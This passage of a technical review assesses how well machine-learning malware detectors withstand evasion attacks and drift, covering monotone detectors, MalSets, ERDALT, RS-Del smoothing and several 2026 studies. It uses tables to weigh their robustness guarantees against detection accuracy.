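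The competition results can't confirm this explanation, because Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues didn't report how the ordinary network does on altered apps. C-PCT kept about 60% of its detections on those apps, even though its method is designed for learning over time, not for withstanding attacks. If the ordinary network did nearly as well as DeepTrust, the training on vectors would explain little of DeepTrust's result. Running the strong and weak networks separately on the same apps would also show whether the sequence matters.

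## Detectors with proven limits on the gap

Unlike DeepTrust's results, a proof of robustness doesn't depend on how well an attack searched. Monotone detectors withstand any number of additions, but the proof doesn't cover removals. Smoothed detectors, which take a vote over many damaged copies of a file, withstand a small number of edits of any kind.

### Why additions can't lower a monotone score

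A detector is monotone if raising the value of any feature never lowers its malware score. If $x \le x'$ means that no feature is smaller in $x'$ than in $x$, then

$$x \le x' \;\Rightarrow\; s(x) \le s(x')$$

If a monotone detector flags a malicious file and the attacker can only raise feature values, every allowed version of the file scores at least as high as the original. The detector therefore flags every version, so the attacker cannot evade it and the risk gap is zero. This is true for any attack budget, even if the attacker knows everything about the detector.

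The linear detector that eight harmless features could fool was not monotone, because those features had negative weights. Raising its negative weights to zero would make it monotone, but harmless features would no longer help it recognize harmless apps.

The proof also requires that adding content to a file never lowers a feature. This is true of a count, such as the number of imported functions, but not of a proportion. For example, adding text without the letter "e" lowers the share of "e" in the file's text. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, by Pierre-François Gimenez and colleagues, therefore states that if no allowed change can lower a feature and the classifier is monotone, no allowed change can turn a malicious verdict into a harmless one.

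Gimenez and colleagues also argue the converse, that every robust detector is a monotone classifier on suitably transformed features. The simplest transformation uses the detector's verdict as the only feature, with 1 for malicious and 0 for harmless. If the detector is robust, no allowed change can lower this feature from 1 to 0, and a classifier that flags every file with a 1 is monotone.

A detector therefore needs to be monotonic only in the transformed features, not in the original ones. For example, an attacker might replace calls to the Windows function CreateFile with calls to an equivalent function. The count for CreateFile falls, but the total for both functions stays the same, so a detector can safely use the total.

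The published proof is slightly incomplete. The paper defines robustness by the verdict, but the proof assumes that allowed changes never lower the score. With a threshold of 0.5, a robust detector's score could fall from 0.9 to 0.8 without changing the verdict. Using the verdict as the new feature avoids this problem. The result still has limited practical use, because finding the right transformation may be as hard as building a robust detector.

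### ERDALT

ERDALT (Empirically Robust by Design with Adversarial Linear Transformation), by the same researchers, tries to learn the transformation from examples of malware before and after alteration. Subtracting the original feature vector from the altered one gives a perturbation vector. In the CreateFile example, it contains −1 for one function, +1 for the other and 0 everywhere else. The first layer of ERDALT's neural network computes weighted sums of the features, and training penalizes the network if a perturbation vector lowers any of these sums. The remaining layers are monotone.

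Gimenez and colleagues prove that this design is robust if the attacker's transformations can produce only a finite set of perturbation vectors and the developer knows all of them. An attacker who makes several changes in a row adds several of these vectors to the original. The first layer is linear and none of its outputs for these vectors is negative, so adding the vectors can't lower its outputs or, therefore, the final score.

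A real ERDALT detector is unlikely to meet these conditions. Inserting the same block of data shifts the byte frequencies more in a small file than in a large one, so a single transformation can produce a huge number of vectors. The developer knows only the vectors in the examples, and a training penalty doesn't guarantee that the network satisfies the condition even for those. The paper describes ERDALT as "not certifiably robust".

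In the experiments, each defense could learn from 1,033 altered files. The researchers then ran eight attacks, with a limit of 60 seconds each, on 200 malicious Windows programs that the detector had caught. The table shows the share that withstood all eight, along with the AUC, which is the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one:

| Detector | Features | AUC | Withstood all attacks |
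|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | EMBER | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone network | EMBER | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| ERDALT | EMBER | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | EMBER | 85.5% | 100% |
| Random forest | EMBER features that never fell in the examples | 95.2% | 100% |
| Ordinary network | 40 chosen by hand | 89.9% | 100% |
| Monotone network | 40 chosen by hand | 69.0% | 100% |

Only the last of the four perfect scores is proven, and the proof assumes that attackers can't lower any of the 40 features. The researchers chose features that are hard to reduce without the malware's source code, such as the number of sections. The other three scores come from tests on 200 files, so even against the same attacks, the true evasion rate could be as high as 1.5%. A stronger attack might succeed much more often.

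The monotone network did worse on EMBER features than the ordinary one because EMBER includes many proportions that can fall when content is added to a file. ERDALT clearly improved on both networks, but a random forest that excluded every feature whose value had fallen in the examples did better than ERDALT on both measures.

### MalSets

*More Is Never Less*, by Alexander Herzog and colleagues, tests monotone detectors on a much larger scale, using 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. It counts an app as malicious if at least two antivirus products on VirusTotal flag it. The researchers trained each detector on apps from 2021, used the first half of 2022 to choose settings, and tested on the following 30 months. Every month, they also trained each detector on the correct labels of the 400 new apps for which its predictions were least certain.

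Their own detector, MalSets, scores an app as follows:

1. A general-purpose text encoder converts each Drebin feature, such as the name of a permission, into 3,072 numbers.
2. A small neural network reduces these to 200 numbers, none of them negative.
3. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps the largest value that any of the app's features has there.
4. The score is a weighted sum of these 200 maximums, and no weight is negative.

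An ordinary neural network on Drebin features adds values where MalSets takes the maximum. Its first layer stores a list of weights for each feature and adds up the lists for the features that are present. Suppose that a malicious feature has the value 3 in some position and that each of ten harmless features has −0.5. With all of them present, the sum is −2, and nothing in that position shows that the malicious feature is still there. The maximum is still 3. If $r_j(S)$ is the maximum in position $j$ for an app with features $S$, and an attacker adds the features $o$, then

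$$r_j(S \cup o) = \max\{r_j(S),\, r_j(o)\} \ge r_j(S)$$

Taking the maximum isn't enough by itself. Harmless additions can still raise other positions, and if the last step gives those positions negative weights, the score falls. Herzog and colleagues tested the parts of the design separately. The white-box attack in the table knows the whole model, and its evasion rate is the average over the test months:

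| How the detector combines features | Last step | Features it can see | F1, no attack | White-box evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (DeepDrebin, a network from 2017) | ordinary | 10,000 | 37.5 | 100% |
| Maximum | ordinary | 10,000 | 45.7 | 99.5% |
| Maximum, with text encoder | ordinary | all | 48.1 | 96.5% |
| Maximum, with text encoder (MalSets) | monotone | all | 38.4 | 0% |
| Sum, with text encoder | monotone | all | 36.3 | 0% |

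Taking the maximum preserves the malicious evidence, but it hardly hinders the attack if the last step is an ordinary one. When the last step is monotone, a sum is just as safe as the maximum, provided that no feature contributes a negative value, but it is less accurate. Its F1 score is about two points lower, probably because a hundred weak features can add up to the same total as one strong feature.

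### Five attackers and up to 100 additions

The comparison includes twelve existing detectors, one of which is monotone. The attackers add fragments of code from harmless apps, choosing from a collection of 33,280. An attack stops when the detector classifies the app as harmless or after 100 additions. The table gives the average evasion rate over 13 non-monotone detectors, which are the other eleven existing ones and two versions of the researchers' own:

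| Attacker | How it chooses additions | Average evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Blind random | at random, with no knowledge of the detector | 62.3% |
| Informed random | at random, among fragments that add a feature the detector can see | 82.8% |
| AdvDroidZero | by a search guided by the detector's responses | 61.3% |
| EvadeDroid | at random, keeping only additions that lower the score | 89.5% |
| White-box | the fragment that lowers the score most at each step | 96.4% |

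Nine of the 13 detectors had a white-box evasion rate of 100%. The blind random attack is perhaps more worrying, because it requires no knowledge of the detector's features or model and still got most of the detected malware past the detectors. The most robust of the 13 was RAMDA, a neural network detector from 2021, with evasion rates of 12.2% under the blind attack and 64.4% under the white-box attack.

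None of the attacks succeeded against the five monotone detectors. The proof implies this result, so the test mainly checks that the software works as intended.

Herzog and colleagues calculated the altered apps' features without building the apps. They took the features that each fragment adds, including side effects, from a precomputed list and merged them with the app's own features. The rates for the 13 other detectors therefore assume that every app would still work with up to 100 extra fragments, which the researchers describe as a high-dose stress test. A smaller budget would probably lower these rates. The zero rates for monotone detectors don't depend on this assumption, because the proof covers every possible addition, including those that would break the app.

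### What the guarantee costs

Making a detector monotone reduced its F1 score in every design. The last two columns show what happens when the white-box attacker alters all the malware that the detector catches:

| Design | Ordinary, no attack | Monotone, no attack | Ordinary, under attack | Monotone, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 | 2.3 | 38.4 |
| Drebin's linear model | 30.5 | 23.6 | 0.0 | 23.6 |
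| Decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 0.0 | 23.9 |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 13.1 |

MalSets loses 20% of its F1 score and DeepDrebin loses 65%. When only DeepDrebin's last layer was constrained to non-negative weights, its F1 score fell to 17.5, and the white-box attack still succeeded every time because additions could lower the values that earlier layers passed on.

Some of the loss is unavoidable. If a harmless app has every visible feature of a malicious one and a few more, a monotone detector must score the harmless app at least as high, so it can't flag the malware without a false alarm. This problem affects 32% of the malware with a vocabulary of 10,000 features, 14% with 100,000, and 3% with all features. The text encoder helps because it can represent any feature, including the many that first appear after training.

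Whether the guarantee justifies a lower F1 score on unaltered malware depends on how much malware is altered to evade the detector. In the MalSets design, the monotone version would have the higher F1 score once the ordinary version lost about a quarter of its detections, which would lower the ordinary version's score from 48.1 to 38.4 if its false alarms stayed the same. The white-box attack evades the ordinary version 96.5% of the time, so it would cause that loss if about 26% of the malware used it. The blind random attack succeeds 46.9% of the time, so about 53% of the malware would have to use it.

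Retraining may also be an alternative. In another test, the white-box attacker altered all malware from January 2022 onward, and the 400 apps that analysts labeled each month could include altered ones. The ordinary version's evasion rate was only 24.5%, and its F1 score was 36.7, close to the 38.4 of MalSets. But its F1 score fell to 30.3 when the attacker kept adding fragments to each app until the detector was confident enough that the app wasn't sent to an analyst.

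The monotone version also seems to fall further behind the ordinary one as apps change. During the first half of 2022, the ordinary and monotone versions had F1 scores of 79.3 and 76.9, a difference of 2.4 points. Over the next 30 months, the difference was 9.7 points. The researchers chose the settings on the earlier months, so both versions' scores for those months are probably somewhat too high.

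### Removals and poisoning

The proof doesn't cover an attacker who removes or disguises malicious features. Herzog and colleagues leave such changes out of their tests and call removing malicious features without breaking the malware an open problem. Monotonicity also doesn't guarantee that MalSets can withstand the removal of harmless features, although they write that it protects against this. If adding a feature can never lower the score, then removing one can never raise it. If a harmless feature has the largest value in some position, removing it could push the score below the threshold.

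Monotonicity doesn't prevent poisoning either. In a poisoning attack, someone plants misleading examples in the training data, such as harmless apps with features typical of malware. A detector trained on these apps may give those features less weight. The guarantee would still hold, but the detector would miss more unmodified malware.

### Voting over shortened copies

Detectors that read raw bytes need a different kind of proof, since an attacker can overwrite and delete bytes as well as add them. Randomized smoothing classifies many randomly damaged copies of a file and takes a vote. If the attacker changes only a small part of the file, most of the damaged copies may contain none of the changes.

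*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) damages the copies only by deleting bytes, each with the same probability $p$. A version of MalConv trained on copies damaged this way then classifies 1,000 of them. When $p$ is 99.5%, for example, each copy keeps about 0.5% of the file's bytes, but together the copies include more than 99% of them.

Suppose that a share $\mu$ of the copies get the verdict "malicious" and that the attacker overwrites $r$ bytes. With probability $p^r$, a copy loses all $r$ of them. What remains is exactly what the same deletions would have left of the original file, so its verdict doesn't change. The attacker can influence only the other copies, a share of $1 - p^r$. The detector still flags the file if

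$$\mu - (1 - p^r) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

which gives a certified distance of

$$r^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(3/2 - \mu)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

With $p = 0.995$, a unanimous vote certifies the file against changes to 138 bytes. A vote share of 95% gives 119 bytes and a share of 75% gives 57. Huang and colleagues prove that inserting or deleting a byte does no more damage than overwriting one, so the limit applies to any mixture of the three. Nobody can compute $\mu$ exactly for a real file because there are too many possible copies, so the researchers estimate a lower limit from another 4,000 copies. The certificate then holds with 95% probability.

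A higher deletion probability certifies larger changes but leaves the classifier less to work with. The researchers tested this on Sleipnir2, a collection of Windows programs from public sources, and on VTFeed, which comes from VirusTotal:

| Data | Deletion probability | Accuracy, unaltered files | Median certified distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | no smoothing | 98.9% | none |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
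| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |
| VTFeed | no smoothing | 98.9% | none |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 bytes |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 bytes |

For 91% of the Sleipnir2 test files, RS-Del at 99.5% deletion gives the correct label and certifies that no change of up to 128 bytes will alter it. The adversarial risk for such changes is therefore at most 9%, apart from the small chance that a certificate is wrong. The empirical risk is 3.5%, so the gap is at most 5.5 percentage points.

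The drop in accuracy looks larger on malware alone. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the ordinary network misses 1.8% of the malicious files and RS-Del misses about 7%. Smoothing is also slower. Certifying the test set with unoptimized code took 65 hours of computing at a deletion probability of 95%, while the ordinary network classified it in five minutes.

The researchers found a way to get more protection with little loss of accuracy. Malware authors gain nothing when a detector flags a harmless file, so the detector can give up most of the certified distance for harmless files. If 5% of the votes are enough to flag a file, an attacker has to change many more votes to evade detection. The researchers made the underlying network stricter to keep the false positive rate at 0.5%. The median certified distance for malware rose from 137 to 578 bytes, and the share of missed malware hardly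 changed.

Ponte and colleagues adjusted the other models in EXE-Bench to a false positive rate of 1%, but not the certifiable ones, because they were concerned that this might interfere with the certificates. RS-Del shows that a certificate can allow for such adjustments if the proof includes the threshold. Several of the models in EXE-Bench use de-randomized smoothing, which cuts a file into fixed pieces, classifies each one and takes a majority vote, so the certificate involves no chance. If 80 of 100 pieces are classified as malicious, an attacker who can affect only 29 of them can't change the majority.

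### Certified distances and realistic attacks

Huang and colleagues also ran published attacks that change far more than the certificates cover. These tests used a deletion probability of 97%, for which the certified distance is at most 22 bytes. The table gives results for Sleipnir2:

| What the attack changes | Median size of change | Evasion, ordinary network | Evasion, RS-Del |
|---|---|---|---|
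| Header fields that don't affect the program | 17 bytes | 0.6% | 0% |
| An obsolete header | 58 bytes | 0% | 0% |
| Location of code within the file (white-box) | 17.2 KB | 73.8% | 56.7% |
| Unused space (white-box) | 34.7 KB | 57.9% | 85.3% |
| New sections from harmless programs | 2.1 MB | 99.2% | 54.1% |

The only attacks small enough for the certificates in the first table to cover are the two header attacks, and these hardly ever fooled even the ordinary network. The attacks that did work made changes more than 100 times the median certified distance of 137 bytes, and the largest changes were about 15,000 times that distance. Under the 5% voting rule, the largest changes are still more than 3,000 times the certified distance. An attacker can copy a whole section from another program in one step, so counting bytes greatly exaggerates the effort.

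The researchers defend the small distances with an example from signature-based detection. In a sample of VTFeed files, 83% of the matches with a widely used set of malware rules depended on fewer than 128 bytes each, so changing that many bytes would evade most of the rules. This is a good reason to care about small edits, but it concerns signatures rather than neural networks.

Beyond the certified distance, smoothing helped against some attacks and hurt against others. The 54.1% in the last row understates the risk. Of the files that the same attack had prepared against the ordinary network, 99.6% evaded RS-Del. The direct attack had missed many evasive versions, and smoothing gave practically no protection against added sections.

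*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the deletion rate to the input, which should suit data of varying length. In tests on natural language, it increased the median number of inputs that a certificate covers by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This number grows very quickly with distance. For a 10 KB program, RS-Del's 128-byte certificate already covers more than $10^{606}$ files, and another 30 orders of magnitude would correspond to only six or seven more bytes.

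### A certificate for rewritten programs?

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing to EMBER's 2,381 features instead of the raw bytes. Its detector is designed to withstand PyMetaEngine, a tool that rewrites a program's machine code without changing what the program does. The detector makes 50 copies of a file's feature vector. In each copy, it sets a random 20% of the feature groups to zero and adds random noise to 10% of the remaining features. Decision trees then classify the copies, and the detector outputs the majority label.

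The share of malware detected was as follows:

| Malware | Ordinary detector | Smoothed detector |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.77% | 99.87% |
| Rewritten | 99.80% | 99.86% |
| Rewritten, with noise in 10% of feature groups | 94.77% | 99.86% |
| Rewritten, with noise in 40% of feature groups | 84.14% | 99.60% |

In Giri and colleagues' experiment, rewriting alone did not help malware evade the ordinary detector, so the experiment can't show that smoothing protects against rewriting. They nevertheless conclude that rewriting significantly degrades the ordinary detector. Its performance drops only after they add artificial noise to the feature vectors, and the smoothed detector had been trained on very similar noise. The added noise is also random, whereas an attacker would search for weaknesses.

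The certificate is a radius in feature space. If the vote implies a lower limit $p_{\text{lower}}$ on the share of copies with the winning verdict, the radius is

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{lower}})$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into standard deviations. With 50 copies and $\sigma = 0.3$, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only about 0.3. The paper says that the verdict is safe within this radius whatever changes PyMetaEngine makes. For this to protect a rewritten program, its feature vector has to lie within the radius, and the paper doesn't establish that. Unless the features are rescaled, one extra byte in the file already changes the file-size feature by 1.

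Giri and colleagues report that most rewritten programs have a cosine similarity of over 99% to the originals, but cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors, not the distance between them. If the original vector has a length of 1,000, a vector with 99% similarity to it is at least 141 away.

The radius itself can also be wrong, because its formula comes from a theorem that requires noise on every feature, and here most features have none. Suppose a decision tree flags a file if a certain feature is zero or above 5, and a malicious file has a value of 5.01. In about 72% of the copies, the feature keeps this exact value. In another 20% it is zero, and in the remaining 8% the noise leaves it above 5 about half the time. The file therefore gets about 96% of the votes for "malicious", and the formula gives a radius of roughly 0.2. But if the attacker lowers the feature by 0.02,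 to 4.99, the share falls to about 24% and the file passes as harmless.

The certificate is therefore invalid for this detector, even for small changes to feature vectors, and it doesn't cover rewritten programs. The high detection rates in the table are still real measurements, but they are the same kind of evidence as any other test against a fixed set of altered files.

### Zero gap, high risk

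A valid proof of a zero gap can still describe a poor detector, since even a detector that catches nothing has no gap. Suppose that a monotone detector catches 40% of malware and an ordinary one catches 95%, and that the best additive attack gets half of the ordinary detector's catches through:

| Detector | Missed, no attack | Missed under attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
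| Ordinary | 5% | 52.5% | 47.5 points |

The ordinary detector has a much larger gap and yet misses less malware, even under attack.

The MalSets study had a similar result. The monotone version of DeepDrebin has no gap for additive attacks, and its F1 score is 13.1 with or without such an attack. RAMDA's F1 score is 36.3 without an attack and 15.2 under the white-box attack. RAMDA has the higher F1 score in both cases, although 64.4% of the malware it detects without the attack evades it under the attack.

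MalSets is more useful than either of them under attack, but a detector can have a zero gap and still miss most malware. An F1 score of 38.4 could mean, for example, that MalSets detects 38.4% of the malicious apps and that 38.4% of its alarms are correct. It would then miss about 62% of the malware even with no apps altered. At the test set's proportion of malware, it would also flag about 6.5% of the harmless apps, compared with the 0.1% that production systems aim for.

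## Tests on later files and other datasets

### Ordinary shift and adversarial change

On malware alone, the risk gap is the detection rate multiplied by the evasion rate. Both rates can change when the files come from a later year or another source, so a gap measured on one test set may not hold elsewhere. Distribution shift is a difference between the files a detector was trained on and the files it classifies. When the difference develops over time, researchers usually call it concept drift. For example, new malware families appear, and publishers of harmless software switch to new programming tools. These changes can happen without anyone trying to evade the detector, whereas an adversarial change is one that someone makes to a file to get it past a detector.

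Suppose that an experimenter tests a detector on 1,000 malicious files from the same period as its training data, then on 1,000 later ones, and finally attacks the later ones:

| Test | Detected | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original test set | 950 (95%) | 50 |
| Later files | 800 (80%) | 200 |
| The same later files under attack | 300 (30%) | 700 |

Detection falls by 65 percentage points, 15 from the shift and 50 from the attack. The drift track of the Android competition measured only the loss from the shift. Chance affects the 15-point figure more than the 50-point one, because it comes from comparing two different samples. With 1,000 files in each sample, its 95% margin of error is about 3 points.

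The attack got 500 of the 800 detected files through, an evasion rate of 62.5%. This rate leaves out the 200 later files that the detector missed without any attack. Suppose the drift had been worse, so that the detector detected only 400 of the later files and the attack got 250 of those through. The evasion rate would still be 62.5% and the risk gap would fall from 50 points to 25, but the detector would miss 850 files instead of 700.

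A fourth test, attacking the original files, would show whether the losses from the shift and the attack can be added together. If the detector still caught 500 of those files under attack, the attack would cost 45 points on the original set and 50 on the later one. Someone who had measured the shift without an attack, and the attack only on the original files, would predict 35% detection on later files under attack (95 − 15 − 45). The true figure is 30%, because the attack lowers detection more on the later files.

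The two kinds of change are rarely this separate in real data. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *REPLICANT* that malware authors keep adapting their programs to avoid detection, so some of what looks like drift is evasion. Yang, Lie and Papernot found in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* that very large alterations can also make malware look so unfamiliar that a drift detector flags it.

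Measuring drift also requires reliable dates. A Windows program contains a compilation timestamp, but Raff and Kapoor (2026), in *Trouble With Time*, found that it is often far from the date when VirusTotal first received the file, for both harmless and malicious programs. The VirusTotal date is more trustworthy, though it shows only that the file existed by then. Raff and Kapoor tried to predict this date from the files, but none of their models could put files in a useful chronological order.

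### Android apps from 2008 to 2020

*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) examines how drift and attacks combine over a long period. It uses KronoDroid, a dataset of dated Android apps, with about 78,000 run on real devices and 64,000 on an emulator. The detectors use either 166 static features, such as requested permissions, or 288 dynamic features, which count the system calls an app makes while running.

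The researchers trained seven types of classifier, from random forests to recurrent neural networks, using three main time splits. In the same-year split, training and test apps come from the same year. In the cross-year split, a detector trained on one year is tested on apps from other years without being updated. In the expanding-window split, the training set includes all years up to a cutoff, and the test apps come from after it.

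The main attack was a transfer attack in feature space. The researchers trained a simple linear model on the same data as the detector, altered feature vectors with a single gradient step against that model, and tested the altered vectors on the seven classifiers. The attack changed four or five features on average, counted after the values were rounded to valid ones. Rounding erased every change that a second attack had made to static features, so that attack's zero success rate is not evidence of robustness.

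Accuracy on unaltered apps fell as the interval between training and testing grew, and so did adversarial accuracy, the share of altered apps that the detector classified correctly. The rank correlation between the interval's length and the loss of adversarial accuracy was between 0.56 and 0.76, where 1 would mean that a longer interval always brought a larger loss. In several settings, especially with static features and early training years, adversarial accuracy fell more steeply than accuracy on unaltered apps. The paper suggests that drift moves apps closer to the detector's decision boundary, so a smaller alteration can cause a correctly classified app to be misclassified.

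The table shows the effect of retraining for the apps run on real devices. Two control experiments help separate the effect of more training apps from that of more years:

| Features | Training data | Training apps | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, altered | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | One year | 3,747 | 86.1% | 59.6% | 18.2% |
| Static | All years so far | 25,386 | 87.4% | 61.5% | 23.6% |
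| Static | Small sample of all years so far | 3,747 | 86.5% | 64.2% | 18.8% |
| Static | Latest three years | 12,646 | 86.0% | 53.0% | 27.8% |
| Dynamic | One year | 3,747 | 78.2% | 77.3% | 0.2% |
| Dynamic | All years so far | 25,386 | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.6% |

With static features, the four training sets gave almost the same accuracy on unaltered apps, but adversarial accuracy varied by 11 points. The small sample from all years had the highest adversarial accuracy, so the range of years seems to matter more for robustness than the number of apps. Retraining on all the data raised adversarial accuracy slightly, even though the attack overturned a larger share of the correct classifications. With dynamic features, retraining made the detectors worse with and without an attack. The attack's success rate was close to zero on these detectors, but it could change each count by at most one.

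The columns aren't fully consistent. If an attack overturns 18.2% of correct classifications, adversarial accuracy can't be below about 70% (86.1% × 81.8%), but the first row gives 59.6%. The mismatch might arise because each column is a separate median over many classifiers and years, so differences of a few points deserve little weight. The success rate also includes harmless apps that a detector flagged because of the attack.

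The attack was transferred and edited only feature vectors, so the study is better evidence of whether adversarial risk rose or fell over time than of how high it was in any year.

### Evasion rates as detectors age

McFadden and colleagues found a similar trend with an attack that adds code fragments from harmless apps. The attacker sees only the detector's verdict and has 20 queries per app. The evasion rate, averaged over many combinations of seven Android detectors and three feature sets, rose from 70.0% on malware from the detector's training year to 78.7% one year later, 89.4% after two years and 95.4% after three.

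These rates cover only malware that all the detectors caught before the attack. Without any attack, the detectors misclassified 63.8% of the malware from 2022 in the main dataset.

McFadden and colleagues also tested whether updating a detector for drift keeps it robust. Here the attacker knew the detector's scores and features but kept using a strategy learned in the training period. The figures are averages over three years:

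| Training | F1 score, no attack | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Ordinary monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Adversarial training at the start, no updates | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training at the start, ordinary monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Ordinary and altered apps in every monthly update | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Ordinary updates nearly doubled the F1 score but barely hindered the attack. They also reduced the robustness gained from earlier adversarial training, unless each update included newly altered apps, as some updates did in the MalSets study's monthly attacks.

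The lowest evasion rates are probably too optimistic because the attacker's strategy never changed. In a separate white-box test of the adversarially trained detectors, the evasion rate was 9.9%. The attacker's tools can also change over time. When McFadden and colleagues trained detectors against only half of the code fragments and then let the attacker use all of them, the evasion rate rose from 8.7% to 91.3%.

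### Does robustness on old files carry over to new ones?

Li, Akil and Bertino studied AdvDA, a Windows detector designed to adapt to drift with few new labels. AdvDA converts each program to an image and classifies it with a neural network. Training rewards the network for classifying files correctly and for representing them so that a second network can't distinguish old files from new ones. The old malware dates from March to May 2024. Each month from July to November, they updated the detector with 500 labeled new files and tested it on the following month's malware. In a typical month, 27% to 50% of the malware families had not appeared the month before.

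The white-box attack edits the image, changing each pixel by up to 2 or 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The black-box attack, MalGuise, rewrites parts of the program's code with access only to the detector's score. Three of the defenses train on altered images and two on altered programs. All five use altered versions of the new files, but they treat the old files differently. The table gives averages over five months and three false positive rates, with evasion rates measured on the common malware set. For the image defenses, it shows the versions trained with the 2-step limit.

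| Altered files in training | White-box evasion, 2 steps | White-box evasion, 8 steps | MalGuise evasion | Detection, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Images, new files only | 28.6% | 99.9% | 15.0% | 68.4% |
| Images, old and new (old altered to cause errors) | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| Images, old and new (old altered to shift predictions) | 3.7% | 86.7% | 11.6% | 69.0% |
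| Programs, new files only | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| Programs, old and new | 100% | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Altering the old images as well as the new ones cut white-box evasion from 28.6% to 3.2%, so altering the old files clearly helped on later malware. But no defense altered only the old files, so the experiment can't show how much robustness would carry over from them alone. Some of the benefit may also come from having many more altered examples, whatever their age, because there were several thousand old files and only 500 new ones per update.

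With altered programs, including the old files reduced evasion by only two points and cut detection of unaltered malware to 31.3%. It also lengthened each monthly update from 0.76 to 18.4 hours. Li, Akil and Bertino suggest that MalGuise's changes are too specific to each program for the detector to learn much from them about others.

Evasion rate alone would rank this last defense first against MalGuise. But if the rates in the table held for all the malware each detector catches, this defense would detect only about 30% of malware under a MalGuise attack, compared with 61% for the undefended detector and 66% for the defense with only new altered programs. For the undefended detector, ordinary misses would account for about 30 of the 39 points lost. Those misses include errors caused by drift and errors the detector would have made without it.

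Neither type of defense reliably protected against the other type of attack, and robustness to small image changes didn't guarantee robustness to larger ones. Training with the 8-step budget reduced evasion at that budget to 12.1% in the best case, but detection without an attack fell to 57.5%.

### One Windows detector on four other datasets

Drift isn't the only reason why a detector may do worse on new files. Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*, trained decision-tree detectors on EMBER and BODMAS, a collection of Windows files from August 2019 to September 2020. They then tested the detectors on four other datasets:

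- **TRITIUM** contains threats in circulation in 2022.
- **INFERNO** contains malware from tools that security testers use to imitate attackers.
- **SOREL-20M** is the large collection from 2017 to 2019 described earlier.
- **ERMDS** contains files from 2022 that its creators obfuscated, for example by packing them or disguising their code.

In a second version, they added ERMDS to the training data. The table compares the same type of detector, which uses 384 of EMBER's features, with and without these obfuscated files. Each pair of figures gives the detection rate at false positive rates of 1% and 0.1%:

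| Test data | Trained on EMBER and BODMAS | Trained on ERMDS as well |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out files from the training datasets | 97.5%, 91.3% | 96.9%, 89.6% |
| TRITIUM | 96.3%, 81.1% | 96.0%, 77.5% |
| INFERNO | 86.5%, 81.9% | 86.2%, 45.2% |
| SOREL-20M | 35.5%, 14.8% | 6.0%, 0.2% |
| ERMDS | 9.4%, 3.0% | in the training data |

At a 0.1% false positive rate, the detector that Vieira and colleagues trained catches 91% of the malware in the original test set, but 15% in SOREL-20M and 3% in ERMDS. ERMDS contains files altered to make detection harder, but neither dataset was designed to attack this detector. The low detection rates therefore reflect empirical risk on other samples, and an attacker who searched for changes that fool this detector could lower them further.

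Vieira and colleagues attribute the poor results on SOREL-20M and ERMDS to changes over time, differences between the datasets, and obfuscation. Time seems unlikely to be the main cause for SOREL-20M, because its newest files are from April 2019, earlier than any file in BODMAS, and the detector did well on TRITIUM's files from 2022. Differences in how the datasets' creators selected harmless files could matter a lot, because a few high-scoring harmless files can force a much stricter threshold.

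The INFERNO results are also fragile because INFERNO has only 1,432 harmless files, so a false positive rate of 0.1% allows about one false alarm. The fall from 81.9% to 45.2% after ERMDS was added might depend on the scores of one or two harmless files. The fall on SOREL-20M is harder to dismiss because it also appears at a false positive rate of 1%. The AUC, the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one, also dropped there, from 95% to 65%.

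Adding obfuscated files made the detector much worse on one outside dataset and brought no clear improvement on the other two. The added files may still have helped with the kinds of obfuscation in ERMDS, since performance on the combined test set stayed high. Finding out whether they help with obfuscation in general would require testing the detector on files obfuscated by other tools.

The failure on ERMDS is easy to miss from the F1 score alone. The detector that hadn't trained on those files scored 83.7%, but a program that flagged every file would score 83.5% if about 72% of the files were malicious. The paper's table of datasets instead lists about 72% as harmless. If the table were right, an F1 score this high would be implausible for a detector that ranks malicious and harmless files little better than chance.

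### EMBER2024's challenge set

EMBER2024 includes a separate challenge set of 6,315 malicious files that none of VirusTotal's roughly 70 antivirus products flagged when the files were first submitted. At least 30 days later, enough products flagged them for the files to meet the dataset's definition of malware.

Joyce and colleagues compared detectors on this set and on the ordinary test set, which covers the 12 weeks after the training period. Their measure, PR AUC, summarizes what share of a detector's alarms are correct at different detection rates, and 1 is a perfect score. They used the same harmless files each time:

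| Malicious files | Number | PR AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 303,000 | 0.997 |
| New families, absent from the training set | 2,709 | 0.899 |
| Challenge set | 6,315 | 0.572 |

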